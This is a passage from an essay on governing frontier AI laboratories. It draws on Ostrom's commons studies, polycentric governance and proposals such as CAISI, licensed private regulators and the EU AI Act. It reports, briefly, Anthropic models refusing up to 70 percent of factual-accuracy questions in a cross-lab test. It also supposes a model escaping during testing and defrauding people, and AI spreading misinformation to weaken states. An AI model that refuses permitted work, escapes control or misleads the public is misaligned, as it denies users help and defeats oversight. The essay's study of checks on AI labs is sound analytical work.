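Spanish historians have made a broader objection. According to Garrido (2011), Ostrom relied on works that defended the huertas as democratic or claimed that the irrigators could change the rules themselves, views that most Spanish experts disagree with. Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *Las huertas valencianas*, also argues that the claims of Glick, Ostrom and the political scientist Arthur Maass need updating. The objection does not change what the books of fines show about how often guards caught people, but it weakens the claim that the guards answered to ordinary farmers, and the closed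 chain depends on that claim.

The figures from Castellón also concern offences by farmers, and don't show how often syndics favoured their friends or what happened to those who did. Ostrom's evidence that neighbours can control one another is therefore much stronger than her evidence that they can control their leaders.

### Testing the principles on other cases

Ostrom first tested her eight principles in the book by comparing arrangements that had lasted with others that were fragile or had failed. She accepted that the lasting ones were bound to fit, since she had derived the principles from them. The failures are more informative, and none of them met more than three of the principles. She rated Alanya fragile, despite its clever rota, because it had no way to limit the number of fishers and no regular forum for changing the rules. This supports the principles somewhat, but there were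 only a handful of failures, and she already knew how each had turned out when she judged which principles it met.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) carried out a much larger test in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They collected 91 studies of forests, fisheries, irrigation systems and pastures from the two decades after the book, and scored each from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). When the two people scoring a study disagreed, they used the lower score. The average was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". Nine purely theoretical works averaged only 2.33, and much of the criticism therefore came from abstract arguments about the principles.

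They also picked out 77 cases and recorded, where they could, whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. A case supported a principle if the principle was present and the community succeeded, or if it was absent and the community failed. Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it. The link with success was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level for every principle except nesting, which was significant only at the 10 percent level.

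The 31 studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles were at least as supportive of them as the rest, averaging 3.97 against 3.60. This makes it less likely that the support came only from researchers who admired Ostrom and found what they were looking for. However, the reviewers knew the theory, and all three worked at Ostrom's university.

I think the selection of cases is a bigger problem.

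Researchers tend to study shared resources whose users have organised something, so places where nobody managed to organise rarely appear in their studies. Many of the 77 cases also lacked information about some of the principles, so each principle was in effect tested on a different group of cases. Nor does a link between a principle and success show that the principle caused the success, since a community that already gets on well may find it easier both to look after its forest and to set up a local court.

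The review measured whether a community looked after its resource, which is different from whether it controlled its leaders. A few families could dominate a village and still keep its forest in good condition.

In her Nobel lecture, Ostrom uses large studies of Nepalese irrigation and of forests in many countries to dispute the idea that users are always worse than governments at organising and protecting such resources. Her claim allows for cases in which governments do better.

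### When users fail to police themselves

The successful communities were alike in more than their rules. Their members knew one another and expected their children to farm the same land, so they had much to lose from a bad reputation. They could usually see who was using the resource, and they were fairly similar in wealth and background. One theft seldom ruined anybody, and outside governments mostly left the communities free to organise.

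Group size seems to matter less than one might expect. Some of the huertas had more than 13,000 farms, but the basic unit was a group of neighbours on one small canal, and the larger bodies grew out of these groups. Ostrom put a small and stable group last in her list of conditions that help users agree on better rules, after a shared belief that they would suffer without a change, similar effects on everyone, a concern for the future, low costs and mutual trust.

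Ostrom also listed reasons why users fail. They may be unable to talk to one another, or may lack trust and a sense of a common future. Outside authorities may stop them from changing their rules. Change may come too quickly for them to adapt. Powerful people who gain from the existing situation may block reform, which amounts to a local tyranny.

In Bodrum, a Turkish fishing port on the Aegean Sea about 400 kilometres west of Alanya, divisions among fishers made it hard to agree on limits. By 1983 the port's 400 or so fishers had split into six groups with different interests, from small-boat coastal fishers to operators of trawlers and tourist charter boats. Almost any limit would have favoured one group over another. A local cooperative tried to mediate during the 1970s but had disappeared by 1983.

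The fishing village of Mawelle in Sri Lanka suffered from rapid change and powerful insiders. Its fishers used huge nets from a beach with room for only two at a time, and they shared the best places and hours by an elaborate rota. The anthropologist Paul Alexander spent two years there and never saw a dispute about whose turn it was, although the village was otherwise quite violent.

The rota worked well with about 20 nets. Then the population grew, and a new road and an ice factory opened the market for fresh fish. Prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. The fishers understood that each extra net left less for the others, and several times they petitioned officials to enforce a legal limit. In 1946 an official agreed to a limit, and for almost two decades the number of nets grew only slowly.

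In 1964 a local entrepreneur, David Mahattea, persuaded a member of parliament to support his request for more nets. A rival faction leader soon did the same through the opposing party, and between them they added 24. The other fishers shut out the new nets by going back to the start of the rota each time they reached the last of the old ones. In 1966 both sides launched at the same time and fought at sea. Mahattea had warned the police beforehand, and three jeep-loads of armed officers arrived in time to prevent a riot. They stayed for weeks to make sure that the new nets got their turns.

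Everyone in Mawelle could easily see the extra nets, and the fishers had been willing to act together against them. Their monitoring worked, but Mahattea could call on politicians and police over whom the fishers had no power.

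## The argument that a higher authority is still needed

The fishers at Mawelle asked for the official limit on nets because they couldn't enforce one by themselves, and in 1964 they needed a higher authority that would stand by its own rule. Their case therefore doesn't show that users should keep the state out of their affairs.

In *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons*, Mansbridge (2014) argues that solving complex problems over shared resources often requires help from higher levels of government, and that Elinor Ostrom thought so too. She finds four roles for the state in Ostrom's book. The state can threaten to impose a solution if the users fail to agree, which Mansbridge calls a "public-interest penalty default". It can supply fairly neutral information, which helps because people tend to believe facts that favour their own side. It can give the parties somewhere to negotiate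 an enforceable agreement at little expense. Once they have agreed, it can help them monitor one another and punish anyone who breaks the agreement.

### The judge behind the California pumpers

The clearest example in Ostrom's book of all four roles is a group of underground water basins near Los Angeles. In the first half of the twentieth century, cities, water companies and landowners pumped water out faster than nature replaced it. Under the law, landowners had the first claim to water under their land, other people could take any surplus, and someone who openly took more than the surplus for five years could gain a lasting right to it. Nobody knew whose claim a court would uphold in a shortage, so it was safest to keep pumping.

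In 1937 Pasadena, the largest user of the Raymond Basin, sued the city of Alhambra and 29 other pumpers. The judge asked a state water agency how much the basin could supply, and its engineers reported in 1943 that the parties were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin that could safely yield 21,900. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land one foot deep.) A full trial would have been expensive, and some of the parties might have lost their water altogether. The parties negotiated instead, and all but one accepted a plan in which everyone cut their pumping by the same proportion, about a quarter. In 1944 the judge made the plan binding on all of them, including the company that had refused to sign.

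West Basin, on the coast, was a harder case. It had about 500 pumpers, and seawater was seeping in as the water level fell. After a lawsuit began in 1945, state engineers found that the basin could safely supply only about a third of what the pumpers were taking. The pumpers would not accept so deep a cut and eventually agreed on a smaller one. It took effect only once the holders of 80 percent of the rights had signed, so that nobody had to cut back alone. The court made the settlement final in 1961.

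In both basins the court appointed a watermaster, at first the state water agency, to record how much each party pumped and publish the figures every year. Pumpers could look up their neighbours' totals and go back to court if somebody took too much.

Ostrom treats the pumpers' agreement as self-government because they wrote its terms. But they negotiated because a judge would otherwise have decided for them, and they could trust the engineers' figures because the engineers worked for none of them. The judge also dealt with the company that refused to sign, which supporters of mutual monitoring have trouble answering. Parties to an agreement can watch one another, but they have no right to bind somebody who stays out, and each will hesitate to give up water while an outsider keeps pumping.

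However, a court was not enough by itself. Pumpers further inland, in San Bernardino County, had the same state law and access to the courts, but they had not reached a comparable agreement when Ostrom wrote. Their area was much larger, and they had less in common.

### The difference between a backstop and a sovereign

Sarker and Blomquist (2018), in *Addressing misperceptions of Governing the Commons*, reply that Ostrom never opposed the state. They trace the misunderstanding to her criticism of the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who claimed in 1968 that only state control or private ownership could save a commons from overuse. Ostrom offered self-government by the users as a third option, and many readers assumed she rejected the other two.

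This clarifies what Ostrom believed, but she may still have been wrong to think that no authority need be supreme. If users succeed only with a state's backing, a follower of Hobbes can attribute their success mainly to the state.

The answer depends on what kind of state is meant. Mansbridge describes local groups nested within state structures that can supply coercion. In *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, McGinnis (2016) describes Ostrom's conclusion slightly differently, saying she found that community self-government was likely to last only inside a broader system that was itself polycentric, with several ways to make decisions and resolve conflicts at several levels. Both accounts place a larger structure above the users, but in McGinnis's account it need not have a single head.

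The California basins fit his version fairly well. The judge could make thirty or so pumpers keep an agreement but had very little other power. He could not open the case himself and had to wait for Pasadena to sue. He relied on engineers from another branch of government for the facts. One party appealed, and the state supreme court reviewed and upheld his decision. The legislature could have changed the water law he was applying.

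The judge was a backstop authority, a higher body that seldom acts but whose power to act makes the agreements below it hold. Hobbes's sovereign also backs agreements, but with unlimited power. A backstop needs much less. It has to be stronger than any one party in the matter under dispute, and other bodies have to be able to stop it when it goes beyond that matter.

Both conditions can fail. The fishers at Mawelle couldn't reach anybody who would overrule the politicians. A backstop can also be too weak. Pasadena could not ignore a judge in its own county, but the same judge would have had no power over a foreign government, or over a company that could move its wells abroad. Mansbridge acknowledges that there is no state at the international level, and for issues such as global warming she wants overarching institutions that could perform the four roles without losing the knowledge and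 commitment of local people.

### How polycentric systems decay

Even an arrangement with a good backstop may not stay in balance. Researchers know surprisingly little about how long such arrangements last.

Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, reviewed the published case studies, many of them about water, fisheries and climate policy. They found ample evidence of both good and bad results but little that explained the difference. The unfavourable cases they cite include Evan Lieberman's 2011 study of South Africa's response to infectious disease. Many researchers assumed that polycentric governance would work well. Others examined a single place carefully but described its circumstances in too little detail to allow comparison with other places.

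Most of the studies covered two years or less. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to rely on independent bodies to check one another, because a powerful member may need decades to gain control of the rest. A researcher who visits for two years will see several formally separate bodies and may be unable to tell that one is slowly taking over. The water court at Valencia has a far longer record, but Ostrom picked it because it had lasted.

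The definition of polycentric governance is also a problem. Baldwin and colleagues note that some scholars count effective coordination as part of what makes a system polycentric, while others treat it as something to test. If effective coordination is part of the definition, polycentric governance can never fail, because any system that fails to coordinate does not count as polycentric. McGinnis comes close to this kind of definition when he says that a truly polycentric system would give oppressed people adequate ways to escape rules that the powerful impose on them but do not follow themselves. In 1961, Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors instead left the question of coordination to observation. To say anything useful about AI laboratories, one has to do the same and define the arrangement by its structure alone.

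McGinnis acknowledges that real systems fall short of his ideal and tend towards six failures: structural inequities, a bias towards small changes, high complexity, deep structural fissures, poor coordination and an unclear purpose. Complexity directly affects oversight, because when many bodies share responsibility for a decision, citizens may not know which official to blame for a bad result, and it becomes harder to remove anyone for it. Organising a response also takes time and money. McGinnis says that his colleagues at Bloomington expect better public services to make up for this more often than one might think. That may be true of policing or water supply, where residents can judge the service, but it is less reassuring when the arrangement is meant to hold powerful people to account.

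Inequality may be the most dangerous of the six, because it can grow. *When Is Polycentric Governance Sustainable?*, a 2020 working paper by McGinnis, Baldwin and Thiel, examines this problem. Those who do well under the first set of rules gain resources and influence, which they can use to shape the next set in their own favour. The decision centres stay formally independent while the contest between them becomes less and less equal.

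Their example of failure is health care in the United States. Private insurers, employers, hospital groups, professional boards, state governments and federal programmes each control part of it. The country spends more per person on health than any other, yet millions of people have no insurance. Some of this goes back to decisions that few people thought of as health policy. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped employers from competing for workers with higher pay, so many offered health insurance instead, and favourable tax treatment then helped to entrench the practice. Insurers, employers and insured workers all came to stand to lose something if it were replaced. Opponents of reform could block it in many places because power was divided among so many bodies.

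Supporters of polycentric governance can reply that participants can repair such systems themselves, for example by setting up a new body when the old ones fail them. The few longer studies that Baldwin and colleagues found suggest that dissatisfaction with results can lead people to change the system over time. McGinnis also thinks that even imperfect systems give people several ways to improve them. But these options are open mainly to people who can organise and pay for a campaign, and inequality leaves weaker groups least able to do so.

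This is a good reason to want a higher authority that can break up an alliance or restore a weaker party's rights. However, the groups that have gained most will also try to control that authority, and if it makes the final decision on everything, they need to take control only once. The case studies can't show which danger is worse. To find out, researchers would have to follow polycentric and centralised systems facing similar problems over the same decades.

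### A world authority for AI

Water users can usually survive a badly run basin, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* bases its case for central authority on dangers that people might not survive. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no one knows whether the urn contains one.

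Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home from ordinary materials. Some people would have used one, and even a government that caught 99 percent of them would have lost its cities. He thinks the present world could not survive such a discovery, for three reasons. Governments have only a limited ability to stop people before they act, states have no reliable way to solve their most serious collective problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would want to cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls these three features together the semi-anarchic default condition. He hypothesizes that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves that condition. Leaving it would take much stronger preventive policing, stronger global governance, or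 both.

The farmers of Valencia could tolerate a little theft, but in some fields a single breach could be catastrophic. Under polycentric governance, overlapping bodies often catch what one of them misses, yet they can still leave gaps, and a laboratory might move to whichever country has the weakest rules. In these fields, there is a strong case for making one authority responsible for covering everything.

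Bostrom does not conclude that people should set up a world government now. He accepts that the powers he describes could serve a tyranny and create new dangers, and he offers the hypothesis partly so that others can weigh those risks. His examples also differ from the problem of the apex insider. If millions of people can each do terrible harm, someone has to watch them all. At present only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, and the danger is that their leaders may gain too much power over everybody else. Concentrating power reduces the danger from millions of individuals but may increase the danger from a few leaders.

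In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp drew on the history of other international bodies to consider whether AI needed a central international organisation. A central organisation has more political weight and is more efficient for governments than many separate forums. It may also stop states and companies from taking each question to the forum most likely to favour them. But such organisations are slow to adapt, and they must choose between strict rules that few states will accept and weak rules that many will. They concluded that a well-designed central body could do some good, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than fragmentation. Since fragmentation was likely to continue for a while, they recommended monitoring whether the scattered institutions were organising themselves or failing.

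In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, one of the main developers of advanced AI, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This agency would inspect the most advanced projects and could restrict how they released their systems. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, proposed a stricter system in which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous progress, limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and track AI chips to check compliance.

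An authority that can restrain every laboratory has to know about every large training run and be able to stop it, by force if a state refuses. Whoever directs that authority could halt every project except one. Rivals would then have no models of their own with which to detect or resist what the favoured laboratory was doing. The world would have a new supreme authority, with more power than any chief executive has now, and restraining it would require a still higher one, as in Hobbes's regress.

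The proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China partly avoids this problem because neither country would control the coalition. The two governments do not trust each other, so each would want to verify the other's compliance. This mutual monitoring between two very strong parties resembles Ostrom's waiting farmers more than Hobbes's sovereign. But it would give third countries little protection if the two governments agreed to exempt themselves.

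It may be possible to design a backstop for AI that would give less power to anyone who seized it. An international body could have the power to stop a training run without the power to run a model itself or to choose which company gets its chips. A court could hear appeals against its orders, and member states could control its funding and dismiss its director by a vote that no single state could decide. These limits would slow the body down, which is hard to accept given Bostrom's argument, and would leave it dependent on its members' armed forces if a powerful state ignored an order.

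### One national rulebook for the United States

A smaller version of the same dispute concerns whether federal law should displace state AI laws. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. Supporters of a ceiling say that fifty different rulebooks would burden companies and that AI risks cross state borders.

In 2025 some members of Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. Many state attorneys general from both parties objected that this would remove existing protections without replacing them, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the measure out of a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a lasting limit on state regulation would still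 require an act of Congress or a court ruling.

The more serious proposals for displacing state laws now offer a federal law in their place. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes "reverse federalism", in which states develop the rules first, Congress adopts the best of them, and federal law then displaces state laws on the same frontier risks. OpenAI would start from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Companies would have to test for severe risks, publish their safety plans, pay for annual independent audits, report serious incidents, secure unreleased models against insiders and protect whistleblowers. States could still legislate on other matters, such as protecting young people.

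There are good arguments for a federal role. As OpenAI notes, the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computers and experts on biological and nuclear weapons that no company can match. No state agency can match them either. But OpenAI also says that the three state laws already share common requirements and fit with international approaches. If so, companies do not face fifty conflicting sets of rules on frontier safety, and the case for a federal ceiling is weaker than the case for a federal floor. A ceiling would also end the process that OpenAI credits with producing good rules, because states could no longer try out improvements.

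The states might have little defence if Congress chose a ceiling. After *Garcia*, they depend mainly on national politics to protect their authority, as Vincent Ostrom complained.

OpenAI's plan gives the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI says it prefers several sources of expertise to a "single institutional gatekeeper".

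CAISI would therefore perform some of Mansbridge's four roles, supplying relatively neutral information and helping with monitoring. Companies would face penalties for failing to test and report as required, but nobody at CAISI could threaten to impose a worse outcome on a laboratory that tested its model, published the results and released the model anyway. Leaving the release decision with the laboratory's leaders keeps CAISI from becoming a new apex, but those leaders are the group an apex insider would come from. OpenAI, one of the companies the law would bind, has an obvious interest in keeping that decision.

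A rule about public release would also do little about a leader who kept a powerful model for private use. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second requirement, that CAISI-certified assessors periodically examine the most advanced developers, including the models they use internally. Those assessors could discover a problem between releases, but they would report to CAISI, which still could not order the laboratory to stop.

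One could give CAISI that power, but its director would report to the commerce secretary or another official of similar rank, whom the president can dismiss. OpenAI also wants the government to have enough computing capacity to deploy frontier AI itself when national security requires it. A president who wanted to protect a favoured laboratory, or to misuse a model directly, would then have influence over both the evaluator and the computers. If Congress had overridden the state laws, officials in California and New York might still learn what was happening, but they would have no state frontier safety law to enforce.

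## The argument for many overlapping checks on frontier AI laboratories

Supporters of overlapping checks object to giving any single office influence over both the evaluator and the computers. A body able to stop a frontier laboratory needs inspectors, secure computers and the power to give orders, and anyone who planned to misuse AI would want to control it. Making the body too weak to be worth controlling would also leave it unable to stop a laboratory. Supporters conclude that no single overseer is likely to be both strong enough and trustworthy enough. They would divide the job among several bodies with different interests, so that no single bribe, threat or election could win over all of them.

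*From Firms to Computation* (2025) briefly argues that scattered veto points make a system harder to manipulate from the centre. It also predicts that jurisdictions that try different rules will find good ones sooner.

The argument depends heavily on the checkers being independent. Suppose a chief executive is secretly misusing a model, and eight bodies each have a 30 percent chance of noticing. If they look separately, the chance that at least one notices is about 94 percent (one minus 0.7 to the eighth power). If all eight rely on the same safety report, written by the chief executive's staff, they will mostly notice or miss the misuse together, so the chance stays close to 30 percent. Somebody must also act on the discovery, and the veto points that can block a takeover can also block a response.

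### A balance among people, states, companies and AI

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, treat AI governance as a problem of constitutional design. They think lawmakers keep classifying AI as something familiar, such as a product or a platform, and so overlook the power that some AI systems already exercise. They would count those systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They don't claim that AI is conscious, since people treat states and companies as actors because of their position and effects, even though those aren't conscious either.

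Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list ways in which each of the four can limit the others. People can vote against a government or boycott a company, the state can tax companies or ban an AI system, and companies control how they train their systems. Their proposed design borrows from Madison and aims to ensure that "no single actor can become the final arbiter everywhere at once". Local communities could veto the use of an algorithm in their area, public and open-source projects would compete with private ones, and an AI system's authority to make decisions would lapse unless somebody renewed it. At the centre, an independent oversight body could subpoena evidence, and the state would have its own AI infrastructure.

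Some of the checks on their list are undesirable because they limit the state in ways that make oversight worse. Companies do this by lobbying and capturing regulators, and AI does it by undermining the state's legitimacy with misinformation. The scheme also treats all enterprises as one actor, so it offers little guidance on how one laboratory might check another, or what to do about a chief executive who acts against his own company.

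Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would keep central bodies. They fear that committees will multiply while decisions stall, so they want these bodies to be "lean and high-authority". A small body with a lot of authority is an attractive target, and they rely on courts and legislatures to restrain it, much as Vincent Ostrom did.

### Private regulators with public licences

Another way to divide power is to have several regulators instead of one. Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that ordinary regulation of AI tends to fail, either because legislatures and agencies struggle to turn their aims into workable technical rules, or because they leave the rules to industry and private companies then make choices about values that the public should make.

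Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Each company has to hire one of these regulators but can choose which one and switch later. The government audits the regulators. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would probably have to hire a regulator under this system.

Regulators that compete for customers may be tempted to go easy on them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early version of the proposal, argues that they would not compete on quality, because each must show that it achieves the government's outcomes to keep its licence. That could work where the outcome is common enough to measure, such as accidents in two fleets of cars. But a government can't compare two regulators by how often their customers try to seize power, because it would probably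 see no attempts under either regulator until the first serious one. It would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires the technical knowledge it was short of in the first place.

Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to work across borders, with a licence from each government concerned. This could make them harder to capture, because no single government could dismiss them. A regulator licensed in California, France and Japan could lose one licence and keep operating under the other two.

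*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on their idea and argues at greater length against a single government regulator. Regulated companies often shape the rules, even without corruption, because officials depend on their expertise. Ball also worries that a single regulator would give other interest groups one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, who may all lose business to it. He thinks elected legislatures should settle these conflicts. He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator, because the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips lacks money and modern computers even though it often has support from both parties.

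Ball proposes that a legislature create a commission to license private oversight bodies. A developer could opt in to having one of these bodies audit it every year against published standards. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the body found that it had broken the standards. The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during testing and defrauded people.

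To discourage lax oversight, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every company under that body would then lose its protection from lawsuits. Each laboratory would therefore have a reason to care how the others behaved, as the farmers in Valencia did. But unlike the farmers, who could watch their neighbours from the next field, a laboratory would have no right to inspect another and could only move to a stricter body if it grew suspicious. The threat also becomes less believable if most laboratories choose the same body, since revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits.

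Ball's plan would regulate the whole company instead of particular models. Auditors could therefore look at internal systems and business practices as well as public releases, which would help against an apex insider. However, the scheme is voluntary, so a chief executive with something to hide could stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits.

Ball calls the commission "the source of all authority" for the private bodies. By Vincent Ostrom's standard, these bodies hold only delegated power, because the commission can take it back. But the commission would not be a sovereign in Hobbes's sense, since Ball would deny it broad powers to make rules and the legislature could change its mandate. It looks more like a backstop authority. Some of its members would come from government science agencies, and Congress and the president would choose the others.

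California has adopted a milder version of licensed private oversight. SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors of AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a 2026 announcement from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney. A state agency will direct the framework, which sets requirements for the assessors' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. McNerney's office lists no protection from lawsuits among the law's provisions, so a laboratory's main reason to hire an IVO may be its own reputation. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, from 2027 at the earliest, and would let people report auditors' misconduct.

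### The Ostroms' ideas applied to AI

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) apply polycentric governance to frontier laboratories. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time to help. Those people must also face consequences if they fail to act. Being able to warn, audit or publish is not enough. They write that, by this standard, no laboratory has yet described who outside the company can stop anything.

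The argument draws on Elinor Ostrom for an arrangement in which several partly independent bodies watch one another, each with a means of influence that the others lack. A laboratory can publish a list of who holds which powers without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Legislatures can attach conditions to funding for military AI programmes, including secret ones. Investors can vote their shares or withhold money. Hospitals and banks can refuse to buy from a laboratory that cannot tell them who checked its system and who could have stopped it.

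Rosenbacke and colleagues hope this will reward openness, because a hospital has to defend its decisions to patients and will prefer a supplier that helps it do so. They admit that if buyers don't ask for openness, the first laboratory to open up will take on the burden and get nothing for it. Three of the four also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they would benefit if buyers started asking.

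Most of the levers that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose act on the laboratories and the companies that use AI. They also want a supervisor inside each laboratory with the authority to stop certain actions, and an independent body above the supervisor. As for who would check that body, they say there is "no last checker, only the next one". This accepts an endless chain of checkers, which the farmers of Valencia avoided by watching the guards themselves. The proposal goes some way towards this, since the independent body would publish its funding, decisions and mistakes and would dissolve if nobody used it. To avoid the endless chain, the hospitals and investors would also need some way to remove a bad supervisor.

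Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies all eight of Elinor Ostrom's design principles to shared data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy, with examples such as data cooperatives and publicly funded supercomputers. These resemble the resources Ostrom studied more than a private laboratory does, so her principles probably fit them better. He finds that graduated sanctions are the least developed part of these arrangements. Kleiner (2026), in *Governance of AI and by AI*, proposes "reflexive polycentric control" as part of a general framework for comparing political regimes.

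Other papers use "polycentric" more loosely. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) calls for polycentric governance so that oversight does not depend on a "single fragile layer". Developers would test their systems, the organisations that deploy them would monitor the results, and the public would criticise, but enforcement would fall to regulators and the courts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term to describe AI agents from different organisations that work together without a central authority, for example by adopting common ways to prove their identity.

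By the 1961 definition, separate rule-makers form a polycentric system only to the extent that they take one another into account. Two agencies that never read each other's findings may double a laboratory's paperwork and still miss the same problems. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, point to collections of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 international standards, and find that companies are unsure which rules to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance.

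### Who can check a laboratory in October 2026

The table lists the main bodies and people that might check a frontier laboratory. Many of their powers are voluntary, and some have not yet come into force.

| Checker | What it can see | What it can do to a laboratory | Who can check it in turn | Does the power exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratories | Released models; unreleased ones only by invitation | Publish test results or refuse to do business | The other laboratory, by the same means; competition authorities | Only by consent; OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models in August 2025 |
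| US states | In California, safety plans, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Fine it for failing to publish or report | Courts, Congress and state voters | California's SB 53 since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 |
| US federal agencies | Documents that investigators demand; models that companies submit for testing | Sue over unfair or deceptive conduct; recommend changes to a model | The president, Congress and courts | The Federal Trade Commission is investigating; testing and the White House accord are voluntary |
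| European Union | Technical documents, and the model itself for evaluation | Fine it; restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market | EU courts and member states | Since 2 August 2026 |
| China | What the United States agrees to share | Complain to the US government | The United States, in the same way | Only a dialogue, announced in September 2026 |
| Insurers | What the laboratory tells them | Refuse cover, raise the price or set conditions | Insurance regulators, courts and competing insurers | Yes, but a laboratory may go without insurance |
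| Outside evaluators | What the laboratory lets them see | Publish criticism or withhold approval | The laboratory that hires them; under SB 813, the state | Voluntary; SB 813 takes effect in January 2027 |
| Staff | More than outsiders, though often only their own part of the work | Refuse an order, report misconduct or resign publicly | Managers and courts | Yes; SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026 |
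| Press | Leaks, interviews and public records | Publish | Courts, other news outlets and readers | Yes |

The European Union has the clearest power to force a model off a market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use the EU's AI Act to demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In April, before the Commission could use these powers, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concluded that no institution could make a frontier laboratory change, delay or withdraw a deployment. The powers apply to models on the European market, so they may not reach a chief executive in California who keeps a model for his own use. After two months, it is also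 too early to tell how firmly the Commission will use them.

California has some view inside the laboratories because SB 53 requires the largest developers to periodically send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use of frontier models. But as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes, SB 53 gives the state reports and no authority over deployment. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. According to OpenAI, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share requirements with California's law.

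The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce it. The next day, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, so its investigation could reveal more than the accord does. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill and gives nobody any power yet.

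On 25 September the United States announced a channel to China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the most advanced systems (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November. So far the two governments have agreed only to exchange information and talk, which falls well short of mutual monitoring.

Rival laboratories have taken a step toward mutual monitoring. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy,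 which avoided mistakes but made the models less useful.

A competitor has the skill to find faults and a reason to look for them. But when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, each did so with the other's permission, and neither examined the other's unreleased models or its leaders. Shortly before they published their results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models over an alleged breach of contract, as WIRED reported in *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025). Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, but a laboratory with something to hide could refuse that too.

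### Which checks run both ways

Two bodies check each other if each can detect and penalise misconduct by the other. Some of a laboratory's influence over its checkers does not meet this definition. For example, an evaluator that expects to lose its contract after a critical report is being punished for doing its job. *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) argues that every major approach now in operation ties the governing function to the organisation it is supposed to govern. That seems too sweeping for the European Commission or the FTC, but it fits a laboratory's own safety team, and probably many evaluators that the laboratory selects and pays.

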